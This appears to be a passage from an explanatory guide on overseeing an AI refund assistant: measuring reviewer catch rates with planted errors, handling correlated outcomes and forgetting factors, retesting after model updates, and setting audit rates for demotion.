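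Suppose the shop plants 20 wrong refunds over a month and the support worker catches 14. The estimated catch rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 46 to 88 percent. If the worker also corrects five of 100 genuine proposals, the assistant's estimated error rate is 5/0.7, or 7.1 percent. It would be 5.7 percent if the catch rate were 88 percent and 10.9 percent if it were 46 percent, so 20 planted errors are too few to tell whether the assistant is below the 6 percent limit.

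Planted errors should also resemble real ones. Staff will think of a wrong amount more easily than a wrong exchange-rate date, but a reviewer who catches every wrong amount may still miss wrong dates. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests including near misses from past work. Experts first establish the right answers with enough time and resources. The company then measures what reviewers catch under their normal workload, because a test during a quiet period would overstate how well they perform.

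*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch an agent's errors. Most of the evidence on reviewers also concerns proposals that wait for approval, and Jarmak notes that researchers have rarely tested whether such findings apply to actions an agent takes by itself.

### Outcomes with a shared cause

The 49-outcome test assumes that the outcomes are independent. Suppose the shop's 49 foreign gifts involve seven currencies, with seven gifts in each, and the assistant gets either every refund in a currency right or every one wrong. One refund per currency would then provide as much evidence as all 49.

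With seven independent outcomes, the upper bound on the share of currencies the assistant gets wrong is 34.8 percent. A shop that counted all 49 refunds as independent would calculate an upper bound of 5.9 percent and promote the assistant. The shop would do better to collect refunds in more currencies than to collect more in the same seven.

Outcomes can also depend on the season. If the shop runs all its trials in the first week of January, most of the refunds may be for Christmas presents from a few popular product lines. A random sample of that week's refunds would represent that week well but provide little information about refunds in July.

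### Letting old outcomes fade

Old outcomes become less relevant as products, policies and customers change. One way to allow for this is a forgetting factor, which reduces the weight of every earlier outcome each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.98, the newest outcome counts as 1, the one before it as 0.98, the next as 0.96, and so on. After N outcomes, the effective count is

(1 − 0.98^N)/(1 − 0.98)

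With a forgetting factor of 0.98, the effective count can never exceed 50. Reaching 49 takes 194 clean outcomes, almost four times as many as without forgetting. With a factor of 0.97, the effective count stays below 33.4, so the assistant can never reach 49. The upper bound on its error rate would stay around 8.6 percent even after a million clean refunds. A shop that picks a forgetting factor and a minimum count separately may therefore set a minimum that no assistant can reach.

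A factor applied per outcome also affects busy and slow classes differently. With a factor of 0.98, an outcome loses half its weight after about 34 more outcomes. That takes less than a day in a class with 40 tasks a day, but more than a year for foreign gifts at 30 a year. If the changes come from outside, such as a new returns policy, it makes more sense to reduce weights by elapsed time. If weights halve every 90 days, the busy class can reach an effective count of about 5,200, but foreign gifts level off at about 11. That low count is accurate if the shop really changes that fast.

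The shop must also choose the value its estimate returns to as old evidence fades. In Azevedo's example, the estimate fades toward zero, and the agent's estimated success rate settles at 66.7 percent. It would settle at 75 percent if the estimate faded toward 50 percent. Fading toward zero is safer for a class where errors do serious harm, but it can keep a good agent under review forever.

### When the model changes

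Providers often decide when a company has to change models. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), Anthropic retired every Claude 3.x model between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. Every request to a provider's retired model fails after the shutdown date. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide for practitioners, puts the usual life of a version at 12 to 18 months. At 30 foreign gifts a year, the shop would collect 30 to 45 outcomes in that time, fewer than the 49 it needs. It would collect five to nine during the notice period.

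Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured how often new versions of small open models fail where the old ones succeeded. They mainly studied five updates, each within a single model family, which raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the old models had solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed on 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for the large models that companies use.

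On the programming problems, the old model's low confidence was often little better than chance at predicting which programs would break, although on multiple-choice questions the answers that turned wrong tended to be those in which it had lower confidence. The shop therefore can't retest only the refunds on which its old assistant had low confidence.

A shop that updates its AI system should retest all its stored cases and compare the two versions' results case by case. Suppose the old version got 20 of 1,000 stored refunds wrong and the new one gets 15 wrong. The total has improved, but nine of the 15 are new errors, all among 30 refunds for purchases partly paid for with a gift card. The shop should have staff handle that kind of refund again and let the new version handle the rest.

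*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set of cases and on a fresh one. It also suggests counting how often a request leads to a different type of outcome, such as acting instead of escalating. That count is easy to make, but it misses a refund that changes from the right amount to the wrong one, since the assistant acts in both cases. Some differences between versions are due to chance. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) asks each version the same question ten times and counts a change only if it is larger than the usual variation between answers.

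A system's behaviour can also change without a new version number. In a small manual test for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper treats this as a possible sign of an unannounced change, though random variation could also explain a single failure. *Silent Updates* (2026) includes questions for auditing providers, such as whether they disclose which version is running and how much notice they give of changes. A shop that can't get those answers has more reason to keep auditing.

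Hsu and colleagues ordinarily treat earlier evidence as void after a model change that can alter tested behaviour. This is a good rule for actions with serious consequences, but it is too strict for ordinary refunds, where the old version's 2 percent error rate is still a reasonable first guess for the new one. The shop can instead give the old record less weight. If it counts each of the 10,000 outcomes at 1 percent of its original weight, the new version starts with the equivalent of two errors in 100 outcomes.

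Suppose the new version then gets eight of its first 50 refunds wrong. With the full old record, the estimated error rate is still 2.1 percent and the shop does not notice the problem. With 1 percent of the record, the estimate is 6.7 percent and the shop escalates. With no record and a uniform prior, the estimate is 17.3 percent.

Past upgrades can show how much weight to give the old record after a new one. The shop can treat each model version as a related class in the pooling formula. If error rates have averaged 2 percent and differed between versions with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, an old record of 10,000 outcomes is worth about 99, or close to 1 percent. A shop that has been through only two or three upgrades can't estimate this weight well and should give the old record less.

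### When the people change

The track record of the person who receives the escalated tasks can go out of date even faster. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning.

Their system learns how an expert's accuracy changes over time and accounts for whether the expert's recent answers were right. In one test, it sorted images with help from simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. It was right on 93.7 to 94.8 percent of images, against 90.4 to 93.9 percent for a standard system that ignores time. When the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest was too uncertain to confirm. The system also did better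 on chest X-rays and hate speech, but those tests used simulated experts, and the researchers exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to compare.

Most of the gain on images came from the pattern the system had learned in training. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced that gain by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

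The system gets evidence of the expert's accuracy only from the cases it defers. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when the expert's accuracy recovers, and they suggest deferring occasionally to check. If the shop's support worker makes more mistakes late in the day, the assistant should keep more tasks, but the shop should still send the worker a few. Otherwise the shop won't know when the worker is reliable again.

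### Deciding when to demote

Random audits can also show when to withdraw the assistant's permission. Suppose it handles 40 tasks a day in a promoted class, the shop audits 5 percent of them at random, and the error rate has risen from 2 to 10 percent. Each task then has a 0.5 percent chance of being both wrong and audited. On average, the shop catches the first error after 200 tasks, or five days, by which time the assistant has made about 20 errors. There is a 5 percent chance that the first catch takes 15 days or longer.

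Those 20 errors cost 1,600 dollars. Escalating all 200 tasks would have cost 960 dollars, so the delay costs the shop 640 dollars on average. A higher audit rate shortens it:

| Share audited | Average days to first caught error | Errors by then | Daily audit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 20 | $8 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 10 | $16 |
| 25% | 1 | 4 | $40 |

If the auditor spots every error in the audited tasks, the average number of errors the system makes by the time one is caught depends only on the audit rate. At the original 2 percent error rate, a 5 percent audit would also catch its first error after an average of 20 errors, but that would take 25 days. If the auditor misses 30 percent of the errors in audited tasks, the averages at a 10 percent error rate rise to about seven days and 29 errors.

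One caught error is too little evidence for demotion, because a shop that demoted the assistant each time would do so about every 25 days even if nothing had changed. The shop can instead respond to the first caught error by reviewing every task for a while, say the next 80, or two days' work, and demoting the assistant if at least five are wrong. If the reviewers catch every error, an assistant with a 10 percent error rate has a 91 percent chance of demotion, and one with a 2 percent error rate has a 2 percent chance. The review costs 320 dollars, but it stops the errors it finds from reaching customers.

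A smaller rise in the error rate takes longer to detect but does less harm. At a 7 percent error rate, an audit catches the first error after about a week, by which time the delay has cost the shop about 230 dollars. If a single error could ruin the shop, the shop should demote the class as soon as it learns of a relevant change, because an audit would find the error too late.

The audit rate also has to be higher when the volume is low. Auditing 5 percent of 30 foreign gifts a year means checking one or two, so the shop should audit all 30, which costs 120 dollars a year. After a demotion, the shop has no unreviewed work to audit, so it needs shadow trials to find out whether a repair has worked.
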